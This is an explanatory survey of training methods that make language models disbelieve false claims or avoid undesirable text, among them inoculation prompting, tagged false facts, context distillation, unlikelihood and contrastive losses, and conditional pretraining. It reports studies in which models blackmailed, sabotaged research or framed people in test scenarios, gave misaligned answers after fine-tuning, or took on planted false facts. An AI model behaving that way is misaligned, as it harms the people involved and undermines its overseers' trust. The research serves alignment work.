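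In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers, under an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to trivia. Under the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on wrong answers written by another model (off-policy training), and 11.6% after training on wrong answers it had written itself (on-policy training). The on-policy model gave no misaligned answers when instructed to answer trivia correctly. The questions tested for wider misbehaviour, so the results do not show whether the models came to believe the wrong answers.

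Adding written reasoning to the training text also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's wrong answers, 18.4% of its replies under the training instruction were misaligned. This fell to 3.1% when the training text included reasoning that explained why the answer was deliberately wrong. But most of the reduction may have come from something other than the reasoning's content, because the rate was 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted and only its empty markers were left.

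These results all come from supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. None of the three papers tested inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for answers it produces during training. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs in early experiments that the protection weakens with longer training.

### Tying a false fact to a tag

Sutradhar and Roger wanted the opposite result. They trained a model on tagged documents so that it would accept a false fact whenever the tag was present, and it mostly did. Their experiments show what it takes to limit such an effect to contexts where the tag appears.

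Training only on tagged documents raised belief even when the tag was absent. Belief without the tag reached 0.56 at the learning rate that kept it at the untrained level with the full mixture, and 0.67 and 0.77 at higher learning rates. Chat examples made up only 5.6% of the full mixture but were enough to prevent this rise. They included the ordinary requests answered by the original model, some with an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag.

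Most of these requests were not about the false facts, so they did not correct each fact individually. They may have worked because they had the same chat format as the tests and trained the model to keep its old answers in that format. The ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed with their documents did not train the model this way, which may be one reason their disclaimers were less effective.

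The tag also helped preserve the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. They scored each model by subtracting its average probability of "real" for invented things from its average for real things, so a perfect score is 1. The original model scored 0.938, the model trained with tags scored 0.842, and models trained on a single untagged false fact averaged 0.620. Scores fell because the trained models gave invented things a higher probability of being real. That probability was 0.008 for the original model, 0.116 for the tagged model, and 0.343 for the single-fact models.

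A model can act on a tagged fact without believing it. After training, Qwen3.6-27B followed tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it followed them without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. There was better evidence of belief in the smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers used a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten strongest. Just after a false fact in the tag, the count averaged 0.534 per layer in the original model and 0.013 in the trained one.

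A developer could use the same approach to confine negated content to labelled text, by adding unlabelled examples of normal behaviour. But these examples would only preserve the model's existing answers, such as that cakes bake at 350 °F. They would not teach it the truth about an event after its knowledge cutoff, because it has no correct answer to preserve.

### Distilling the warning into the model

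Context distillation trains the model on the answers a warning should lead to, and leaves out the warning itself. A teacher, usually a frozen copy of the model, reads the warning and a question. The student sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The objective is to minimise

KL(p(·|warning, question) ‖ p_θ(·|question))

where θ stands for the student's weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the student gives less probability to answers the teacher favours.

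At each token of the answer, the gradient for a logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's context contains a warning that cakes bake at 350 °F, not 450, and the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 350, 400 and 450. The student starts from the usual 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. One gradient step with η = 1 changes these to 0.743, 0.183 and 0.074. The step lowers the probability of 450, whereas next-token training on the warning would have raised it.

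Developers can also sample answers from the teacher and train the student on them with next-token likelihood. On average, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so both versions have the same optimum. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar when they had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and then trained on those inferences.

The method depends heavily on the choice of questions. A student that has only matched the teacher on direct questions about cakes may still set a smart oven to 232 °C (450 °F). The teacher must also use the warning properly. If it answers "the document above says 450 is wrong", the student learns to cite a document that isn't there. The objective is meant to make the student disbelieve a claim and has no way to make it forget one. If the student would never otherwise have come across the claim, a teacher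 that keeps denying it teaches the student to bring it up.

Sutradhar and Roger tried distillation in the other direction. They fine-tuned each teacher on one false fact, then trained the student to give the same answers with the fact in its tag. The student came close to the teachers' level of belief, but training a separate teacher for every fact took too many resources to do on a large scale.

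### Teaching the wanted behaviour and its reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a related method to teach good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. This method has the same form as context distillation, but the instruction here described good conduct instead of correcting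 a false claim.

The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts. In the first set it often ignored the opportunity, while in the second it more often discussed its values and obligations. Unwanted conduct can therefore appear in training text without doing harm, at least when the assistant considers it and explains why it is wrong. The instruction may have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the assistant's reasons.

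The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, the same rate reached with about 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

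Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail or the test scenarios. In further experiments, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers also describe the reverse of inoculation. Putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training reduces misbehaviour more than training on the same answers without it, because the instruction would normally make the model behave badly. The formula from Wichers and colleagues predicts this, because when the instruction makes the wanted behaviour less likely, the model has more to learn, and more can carry over to ordinary use.

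This approach needs someone to write the wanted behaviour, and it does not counteract bad examples elsewhere in training. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

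## Unlikelihood and contrastive token losses

Apart from distillation, the methods described so far only raise the probability of the text they train on. A more direct approach is to add a term to the loss that lowers the probability of a chosen token. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced such a term, the unlikelihood loss, to stop language models from repeating themselves. Other researchers then tried it on negation and on contradictions in conversation. The main weakness of the unlikelihood loss is that it marks one token as wrong without indicating which token is right. Contrastive losses address this by comparing the unwanted token with a better one.

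### How the penalty changes the probabilities

For a negative token n with probability p_n, the unlikelihood loss is

L = −log(1 − p_n)

It is zero when p_n is zero and grows without limit as p_n approaches 1. The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to p_n is 1/(1 − p_n). From the softmax formula, the derivative of p_n is p_n(1 − p_n) with respect to the token's own logit, and −p_n·p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. Multiplying these gives

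∂L/∂z_n = p_n

∂L/∂z_i = −p_n · p_i / (1 − p_n) for every other token i

A training step therefore lowers the negative token's logit by η·p_n and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. The increases add up to η·p_n.

Suppose a model has absorbed the false claim about cakes. After "Cakes bake at", it gives 450 a probability of 0.6, 400 a probability of 0.3, and the correct figure, 350, only 0.1. One step that penalises 450, with η = 1, has this effect:

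| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 (penalised) | 0.600 | +0.600 | 0.360 |
| 400 | 0.300 | −0.450 | 0.514 |
| 350 | 0.100 | −0.150 | 0.127 |

The false figure loses much of its probability, but most of that goes to 400, which is also wrong. The correct figure gains little because it started with little.

The penalty also weakens as the negative token becomes less probable. If 450 starts at 0.1, with the other two tokens at 0.6 and 0.3, the same step lowers its probability only to 0.087. At a probability of 0.01, the penalty lowers the token's logit by 0.01, while a next-token step on a sentence that asserts the claim raises it by 0.99. A few plain statements of the claim elsewhere in the training data can therefore undo many penalty steps. The weakening also helps, because the loss stops disturbing the model once the token is improbable. Gradient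 ascent, which reverses the sign of the next-token loss, lowers the logit by 1 − p_n, so it lowers the logit most when the token's probability is close to zero.

### The original use against repetition

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages using greedy search, which always picks the most probable next word. Repeats made up 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations, compared with 0.6% in human text.

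They corrected this in two stages. In the first, they added the penalty to the next-token loss at every position:

L = −log p(x_t) − α · Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

Here x_t is the correct next word, c runs over all the earlier words in the passage except x_t, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the second stage, which took only 1,500 updates, the model wrote 100-word continuations, and the researchers penalised the words that belonged to a repeated sequence.

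The first stage reduced repetition under greedy search to 28.3%, and the second reduced it to 5.8%. With beam search, which compares several candidate continuations as it generates text, the two stages together reduced repetition from 52.3% to 1.3%. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose from 25.64 to 26.72, so the model became a little worse at predicting human text. In 82% of comparisons, human judges still preferred its continuations to those of the original model.

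Some of this effect evidently came from weakening whatever the model was likely to write, regardless of which words were penalised. Fine-tuning the ordinary model with a penalty on a random 10% of the words it wrote reduced repetition under greedy search from 42.9% to 25.3% on validation text. Penalising the repeated words reduced it to 13.0%.

Repetition is also unusually easy to target, because a simple program can find the negative tokens and the training text supplies the right word at each position. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) note in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* that negative tokens can be hard to construct for other faults, and they added a reward for text that does not repeat itself. For a false claim, someone has to decide which token makes it false and in which contexts to penalise that token.

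### Teaching BERT to read "not"

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of unlikelihood on negation. It aimed to correct a flaw in BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing a text. BERT often ignored the word "not", completing both "The capital of Cuba is" and "The capital of Cuba is not" with "Havana".

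They wrote a program that negates sentences from Wikipedia by applying grammatical rules. A native speaker checked 100 of its results and found 94 correct. Each training example joined an original sentence to its negated copy, with the object of the copy left blank. For instance, "Humans have a rational soul" was followed by "Humans do not have a rational ____". The loss was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "soul" in the blank. The first sentence serves as a reference because, if it is true, "soul" must be wrong in the second.

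A model could reduce this loss by making "soul" improbable everywhere, including in the original sentence. To prevent this, the researchers added examples in which the second sentence copied the first exactly, with no "not" added. On these examples and on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, they used distillation, minimising the KL divergence between the original BERT's probabilities for the blank and those of the model in training. They trained on 20,000 examples for each objective for five epochs and called the result BERTNOT.

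The test was LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts from four sources, together with a version in which people had negated the statements. The error rate on the negated version is the share of queries for which the model's top answer is the word that correctly completes the original statement. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs for the trained models:

| Source of facts | Negated error, BERT | Negated error, distillation only | Negated error, BERTNOT | Correct on originals, BERT | Correct on originals, BERTNOT |
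|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.61 | 4.97 | 2.10 | 13.53 | 13.97 |
| ConceptNet | 2.24 | 1.19 | 0.73 | 15.65 | 15.49 |
| T-REx | 21.42 | 21.77 | 11.86 | 29.10 | 29.25 |
| Google-RE | 3.76 | 3.99 | 1.10 | 10.24 | 10.31 |

BERTNOT made fewer errors on every set of negated queries, and its scores on the original queries hardly changed. On T-REx and Google-RE, the improvement came entirely from the unlikelihood term, since distillation alone slightly increased errors. On the other two sources, distillation alone produced more than half of the reduction in errors, and the researchers do not explain why. The SQuAD set has only 305 questions, so its error rates correspond to about 26, 15 and 6 wrong answers.

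One pair of queries concerned the developer of iOS, Apple's phone software. The original BERT gave "Apple" a log-probability of −1.8 both with and without the "not". BERTNOT also gave it −1.8 in the plain query, but −3.1 in the negated one, about a quarter of the probability, and ranked "Microsoft" first there. In another example, BERT completed "Charles Nodier did not die in" with "Paris", which is where the French writer died. BERTNOT's top answer was "vain", which completes the sentence sensibly but doesn't address where he died.

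The reference sentence was essential. When the researchers penalised objects in negated sentences that stood alone, the T-REx error stayed at 21.54%, and none of the four sources did clearly better than with distillation alone. This is because most sentences in an encyclopedia are not facts a model can check. For example, given only the negated sentence "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River", the model cannot tell who "he" is or whether "improvements" is wrong, so penalising the word gives it no consistent rule to learn. With the reference present, it can learn that a negated copy should not end the same way as the original. The test queries had no reference, so the model had also learned to apply this rule to facts from its own memory.

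The method was less successful on BERT-large, a bigger version of the model. At the original learning rate, the T-REx error rose slightly, from 22.97% to 23.49%. A rate ten times higher reduced the error to 20.86%, but correct answers on the original SQuAD queries fell from 16.83% to 11.55%. The researchers had reduced the number of examples in each update to fit the larger model on their hardware, and they did not search further for better settings.

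They also tested whether the skill would transfer to judging if one sentence follows from another. After further training on RTE, a small dataset for this task, BERTNOT was 74.5% accurate on examples containing negation, compared with 65.5% for BERT. On two much larger datasets, the gains were only 1.8 and 0.3 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the longer training on these datasets overwrote what the model had learned about negation. Mixing unlikelihood examples into that training did not help.

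BERTNOT learned to interpret "not" but did not learn to disbelieve anything new. For the cake example, the equivalent training pair would be "Cakes bake at 350 °F" followed by "Cakes do not bake at", with a penalty on 350 in the second sentence. A model that believes the temperature is 450 could still say so after this training, and the distillation term would preserve that belief. To change the belief, a developer would have to penalise 450 after "Cakes bake at". This would no longer be training on a denial, because the developer would have removed the warning, decided which token it concerns, and put that decision into the loss.

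### Contradictions in conversation

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the penalty to whole replies. They used pairs of remarks marked as consistent, unrelated or contradictory based on annotators' labels. They first trained a model on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments, then trained it on the consistent and unrelated pairs with next-token likelihood. For contradictory pairs, they penalised every token of the second remark.

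Before this training, the model tended to rate contradictory replies as more likely than unrelated ones. It gave contradictory replies a perplexity of 12.5 and unrelated ones 36.7, so it picked the unrelated reply over the contradictory one only 18% of the time. The researchers think this is because a contradiction usually repeats most of the words in the remark it contradicts. Training with the penalty raised the perplexity of contradictory replies to 248.9 and that of unrelated ones only to 39.4, and the model then picked the unrelated reply 78% of the time. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose from 11.4 to 11.9.

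The model learned to make the same sentence more or less probable depending on the earlier conversation, rather than to avoid it everywhere. When a speaker had said that they did not like running, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the "not" was removed, so that the speaker did like running, training lowered the perplexity of "I love running" from 26.2 to 3.1 and raised that of "I despise running" from 42.8 to 247.1.

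Results were weaker in full multi-turn conversations. The perplexity of contradictory replies rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, although the model's preference for unrelated replies over contradictory ones still improved from 36.8% to 69.8%.

This is good evidence that unlikelihood can teach a model to avoid contradicting what is in its context. It is weaker evidence that unlikelihood can teach a model to disbelieve a claim, because the conversation supplied the truth, and an ordinary question about ovens would not. The method also needed a lot of labelled data, about 110,000 contradictory pairs for the two-remark task.

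A stronger penalty can do more harm to a model's predictions. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues penalised words that the model used more often than people do. With α at 1,000, the most common words fell from 49.1% of its output to 39.9%, almost exactly the human share of 40.0%, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4.

### Comparing the wrong token with the right one

In the cake example, penalising 450 mostly benefited 400. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) identify this as a general flaw of unlikelihood, which raises the logits of irrelevant tokens as well as the right one.

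They also show that the loss can raise a token it is meant to lower. With several negative tokens, the penalty on each one pushes up every other token, including the other negative ones. Suppose a developer notices that 400 is gaining and penalises both 450 and 400. The gradient for 400 is its own probability, 0.3, minus 0.45 from the penalty on 450, or −0.15. The step therefore raises the logit of 400, and its probability goes from 0.300 to 0.389. This happens whenever another negative token is probable enough. It matters for the first stage of Welleck and colleagues' method, which penalises hundreds of earlier words at once.

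The contrastive token loss compares negative tokens directly with the correct token y:

L = log(1 + Σ_n exp(z_n − z_y))

The sum covers only the negative tokens, so the loss is small when the correct token's logit is well above all the negative tokens' logits. The loss does not act on the logits of other tokens, although their probabilities can still shift because all probabilities must sum to 1. If the sum covered every token except the correct one, y, this would be the ordinary next-token loss.

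With one negative token, the step raises z_y and lowers z_n by the same amount, η·p_n/(p_n + p_y). Starting from the same probabilities as before, the three penalties compare as follows:

| Token | Before | Unlikelihood on 450 | Unlikelihood on 450 and 400 | Contrast of 350 with 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.475 | 0.322 |
| 400 | 0.300 | 0.514 | 0.389 | 0.380 |
| 350 | 0.100 | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.298 |

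The contrastive step nearly triples the probability of the correct figure. The size of its update also depends on the relative probability of the two tokens, not on the negative token's probability alone. If both tokens have a probability of 0.01, the contrastive loss moves each logit by 0.5, while unlikelihood would lower the negative token's logit by only 0.01.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the loss reduces repetition in GPT-2 small. They added it to the next-token loss and treated the 60 preceding tokens as negatives. Under greedy search, repeated four-token sequences fell from 50.93% to 0.80%, compared with 14.42% for the two-stage unlikelihood method and 1.14% in human text.

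The comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers had to train the unlikelihood model at a tenth of the learning rate. At the higher rate, it began to write ungrammatical strings such as "blind blind blind". They found that towards the end of a passage, this model gave each chosen word only slightly more probability than many others, which is consistent with the penalty spreading probability over irrelevant tokens.

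The contrastive loss raised perplexity much more on short passages than on long ones. Perplexity rose from 18.01 to 18.72 on long passages, but from 25.95 to 64.01 on passages of 50 tokens, where unlikelihood raised it only to 27.41. Jiang and colleagues blame the difference in length between training and test passages, but this difference affected the other methods far less. Human judges comparing the two models on passages without heavy repetition preferred the contrastive model 48% of the time and the unlikelihood model 43%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

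### Taking the better token from the model itself

A contrastive loss needs a correct token at each position. When the loss is used to reduce repetition, the training text provides that token. But a developer with a collection of abusive replies usually knows only that they are bad, and has no corrected versions to align with them word by word. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) takes the alternative tokens from the model itself.

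At each token of a bad reply, their method takes the k tokens that the model currently considers most probable, leaving out the negative one, and samples one of them according to its probability. If s⁺ is the sampled token's logit and s⁻ is the negative token's, the loss is

L = −log [e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻))] = log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

This is the contrastive token loss with a single negative token and a sampled token in place of the correct one. The total loss is the usual next-token loss on good examples plus this new term weighted by α. The researchers then had the trained model write new replies, used a classifier to label them good or bad, added them to the data, and trained the model again. Two rounds were enough for a large improvement.

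They tested the method on a conversational model with 400 million parameters. One test measured how often it replied safely to abusive messages, and the other how often it avoided contradicting the conversation. Classifiers judged the replies:

| Training | Safe replies | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
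| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The quality of ordinary conversation, measured by word overlap with human replies, did not decline. The 99.9% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same classifier judged safety and labelled replies during training. A separate safety test with a different classifier gave similar rankings. The unlikelihood model was trained for only one round, so it is fairer to compare it with the single-round CRINGE model, which scored 7.8 percentage points higher on safety and 3.0 higher on coherence. On a third task, which used people's ratings of replies in open conversation, a larger model scored 17.8 with CRINGE and 17.5 with unlikelihood, so the choice of loss made little difference.

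CRINGE relies on the model's own alternatives being good enough, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge. This is reasonable for abuse, because most other ways of continuing a reply are less offensive, but it can fail badly for a false fact. In the cake example, a model that gives 450 a probability of 0.6 would sample 400 as the better token three times out of four, and the correct figure one time in four. In the first case, training would teach it to prefer one wrong temperature to another. CRINGE is therefore better suited to teaching a model to avoid a kind of text, where almost any alternative will do, than to teaching it that a claim is false.

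### Unlikelihood in current models

These experiments used models far smaller and weaker than those of 2026, so their results are mainly of historical interest. But language models still have trouble with negation, the problem BERTNOT addressed, as Yoon and colleagues showed with their negated questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation, and 100% of the time when it used a compound one. In the paper's own tests, accuracy changed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not".

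Recent work has mostly applied unlikelihood in other settings. Some researchers use it during pretraining or on risky passages within a document, and others use it to improve mathematical reasoning.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math models on 50,000 correct solutions to which the models assigned low probability. In a second version, they also penalised every token in 50,000 wrong solutions to which the models assigned high probability. They hoped that the probability taken from these tokens would spread to other lines of reasoning, some of them correct. Jiang and colleagues regard this spreading as a flaw, but it is the purpose of the penalty here, because the model will later explore different solutions in reinforcement learning.

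The penalty added little to accuracy. The table gives the average share of problems solved on the first attempt, before reinforcement learning:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.2% | 35.7% |
| Surprising correct solutions | 26.2% | 38.8% |
| The same, plus unlikelihood on wrong solutions | 25.6% | 37.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing better positive examples. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model trained with the penalty was slightly ahead, at 29.0% against 28.4%. Mu and colleagues also had to keep the penalty's weight small, because a large weight made training unstable.

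Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, explain why penalising whole solutions is risky. A wrong solution consists mostly of ordinary words, commas and correct steps, and the penalty falls on these too. It is also strongest where the model is most certain. By the derivation above, the push on a token's logit equals the token's probability, so a comma with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.99, while a doubtful step with probability 0.3 gets only 0.3. Pei and colleagues call this an explosion of the gradient. The push on a single logit can never exceed 1, but the loss has no upper limit, and the strongest pushes do fall on the tokens that least need correcting.

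Their solution is to work out which tokens belong to the mistake. The model first solves a problem and then writes a prompt that would encourage flawed reasoning about it, for instance by acting as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model scores each token of the solution twice, once with this prompt (p_neg) and once without it (p_ref). The difference decides how much each token counts:

G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref)

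A comma is about as probable with the prompt as without it, so G is close to zero. A token that leads to a hasty conclusion becomes more probable with the prompt, and its penalty is proportional to the increase.

The second change limits the penalty itself. Passing −log(1 − p) through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns it into 1/(2 − p). The loss for each token is then

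L = G/(2 − p) + α · p_ref · log(p_ref/p)

where p is the token's probability under the model in training. The last term, with α at 0.01, discourages the model from drifting away from its original probabilities. Leaving G and this last term aside, the push on a token's logit is now p(1 − p)/(2 − p)². It is never greater than 0.125, a value it reaches when p is two thirds, and it falls to about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99.

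Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models in this way on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 2.3 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion model and 6.0 for the 8-billion model. They think the larger models benefited more because they wrote better negative prompts.

The same idea might work on false claims. A developer could prompt the frozen copy to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F and see which tokens of an answer become more probable. These would include "450" and perhaps a mention of 232 °C or a warning about very hot ovens, which a list of forbidden tokens would probably miss. But the loss would still not train the model toward the correct figure, 350 °F. The experiments also covered only mathematical reasoning, so it is untested whether such training would make the model disbelieve the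 claim or only stop mentioning it.

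## Five objectives for pretraining on text scored as undesirable

Most of the experiments so far changed models that had already finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. A developer could also score the pretraining text itself and treat the parts that score badly differently. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of doing this against ordinary next-token likelihood training on the same data.

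They trained models from scratch with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. A program scored every sentence, or every line of code, for one of three faults:

- **Toxicity.** A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or abusive.
- **Personal data.** A detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character.
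- **Code style.** A checker counted breaches of PEP 8, the standard style guide for Python, per character.

The text for the first two tasks came from the Pile, a public collection of documents, and the code came from GitHub.

### What each objective does with a bad sentence

Let x_i be the i-th sentence of a document and R(x_i) its reward, which is the fault score with a minus sign. Next-token likelihood ignores the reward:

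L = −Σ_i log p(x_i | x_<i)

*Filtering* uses the same loss but drops any document whose average reward falls below a threshold t. Training then repeats the remaining documents until it reaches the full number of tokens. Because the average covers the whole document, a toxic sentence in an otherwise polite article stays in the training data.

*Conditional training* keeps every sentence and puts a control token c_i in front of it. This is a "good" token if the reward reaches the threshold and a "bad" token otherwise:

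L = −log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, …)

To generate text, the researchers started with the good token and blocked the model from producing the bad one. During training, they left 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's general predictions.

*Unlikelihood* uses next-token likelihood on good sentences and applies the penalty −α·log(1 − p) to each token of a bad one.

*Reward-weighted regression* multiplies each sentence's loss by a weight that shrinks as the reward falls, with β controlling how quickly:

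L = −Σ_i exp(R(x_i)/β) · log p(x_i | x_<i)

*Advantage-weighted regression* replaces R(x_i) in that weight with R(x_i) − V, where V is the model's running estimate of the sentence's reward. A second term in the loss trains this estimate. A sentence therefore loses weight only if its reward is below this estimate.

Suppose a sentence has a toxicity score of 0.9, and the model gave one of its insults a probability of 0.09. With η, α and β all equal to 1, one training step changes the insult's logit as follows:

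| Objective | Change in the insult's logit |
|---|---|
| Next-token likelihood | +0.91 |
| Filtering | 0 if the document is dropped, otherwise +0.91 |
| Conditional training | +0.91, after a bad token |
| Unlikelihood | −0.09 |
| Reward-weighted | +0.37 |
| Advantage-weighted, V = −0.05 | +0.39 |
| Advantage-weighted, V = −0.8 | +0.82 |

Only unlikelihood lowers the probability of the insult. The two weighted objectives still train the model to produce it, because their weights are exponentials, which are never negative. Advantage weighting does so at almost full strength once the model can predict that the sentence will be toxic. For reward weighting on personal data, the researchers chose β = 10. A 100-character sentence containing one email address would then have a weight of 0.999, so the objective hardly differed from next-token likelihood.

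### Toxicity and general ability

The researchers had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 under next-token likelihood and 0.0011 under conditional training, a reduction of about 92%. As with CRINGE, using the same classifier for training and evaluation probably makes the result look better than it is.

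To measure general ability, they estimated the KL divergence between each model and GPT-3, a far larger model, on text GPT-3 had written. Conditional training best combined low toxicity with low divergence. On the other two tasks, code and personal data, no objective beat it on both measures. Filtering produced the cleanest code, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on both tasks. The weighted objectives reduced the faults only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

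The researchers also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. These are the average scores:

| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

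A model with random initial weights scored 53.4, so reward weighting on toxicity lost most of the benefit of pretraining. The objective may not be the only cause, because the reward-weighted run used batches 16 times larger than most of the others and so made far fewer updates on the same amount of text.

The unlikelihood model's poor results on toxicity may be partly due to a strict threshold. Training penalised sentences that the classifier gave more than about a 0.08% chance of being toxic, which must have included many harmless ones. Conditional training used a similar threshold, but a harmless sentence marked as bad does less damage there, because the model still learns to predict it.

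### Prompts chosen to provoke the fault

In a further test, another language model wrote prompts designed to bring out each fault. Over ten rounds, it wrote new prompts based on examples of those that had worked best. Conditional training and filtering generally held up well, and on toxicity and personal data the conditional model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But scores rose for every objective and showed no sign of levelling off.

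Unlikelihood was by far the most robust objective on toxicity. The most effective prompt against each model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. Some of unlikelihood's robustness may come from damage to the model, since it also did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage.

Unlikelihood was the least robust objective on personal data, probably because every email address is different, so penalising one does little to stop the model from generating another. Abusive language reuses a small vocabulary, so the penalties on each word likely add up over many sentences.

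Conditional training had its own weakness on personal data. When the prompt was a list of email addresses, the model continued the list and scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the worst prompt found for the ordinary model. The good token at the start evidently did not outweigh a prompt full of the personal data it was supposed to exclude.

### Starting early or fine-tuning later

Korbak and colleagues also trained models with next-token likelihood on half or 90% of the data, then switched to the other objectives for the rest. None of these models matched conditional training from the start. On personal data, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when feedback covered the second half, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Using feedback from the start also helped against hostile prompts. After ten rounds of attack, the model trained this way scored about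 as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

Models that started later also received less feedback, so these results do not separate timing from quantity. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using a different kind of annotation. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents, including all those rated harmful. In each comment, the future assistant judges the text by a written set of values. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage, but both trained on exactly the same tokens.

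The early comments led to better choices than late comments did in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. The advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. But late comments worked as well or better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Starting early therefore seems to matter more for a model's values than for its refusals.

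### Is the bad text only filed under a token?

The main objection to conditional training is that it still teaches the model the bad text. The loss on a sentence marked as bad is −log p(x_i | bad, …). The loss on a false document with a disclaimer has the same form, and Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers often fail.

Conditional training differs because the model must also predict all the remaining sentences, each marked with a good token. If it used insults after the good token, its loss on millions of polite sentences would rise. The good sentences therefore have the same effect as plain statements of the true figure in the cake example.

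Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, describes the method as Bayesian conditioning. An ideally trained model would satisfy

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Suppose 1% of sentences are toxic, and the scorer marks 10% of all sentences as bad, including every toxic one. An ordinary model would write toxic sentences 1% of the time. The conditional model would never write them after the good token, but would write them 10% of the time after the bad one. So the objection is correct about what the model has learned, and anyone who can insert the bad token can get more toxic text than an ordinary model would produce.

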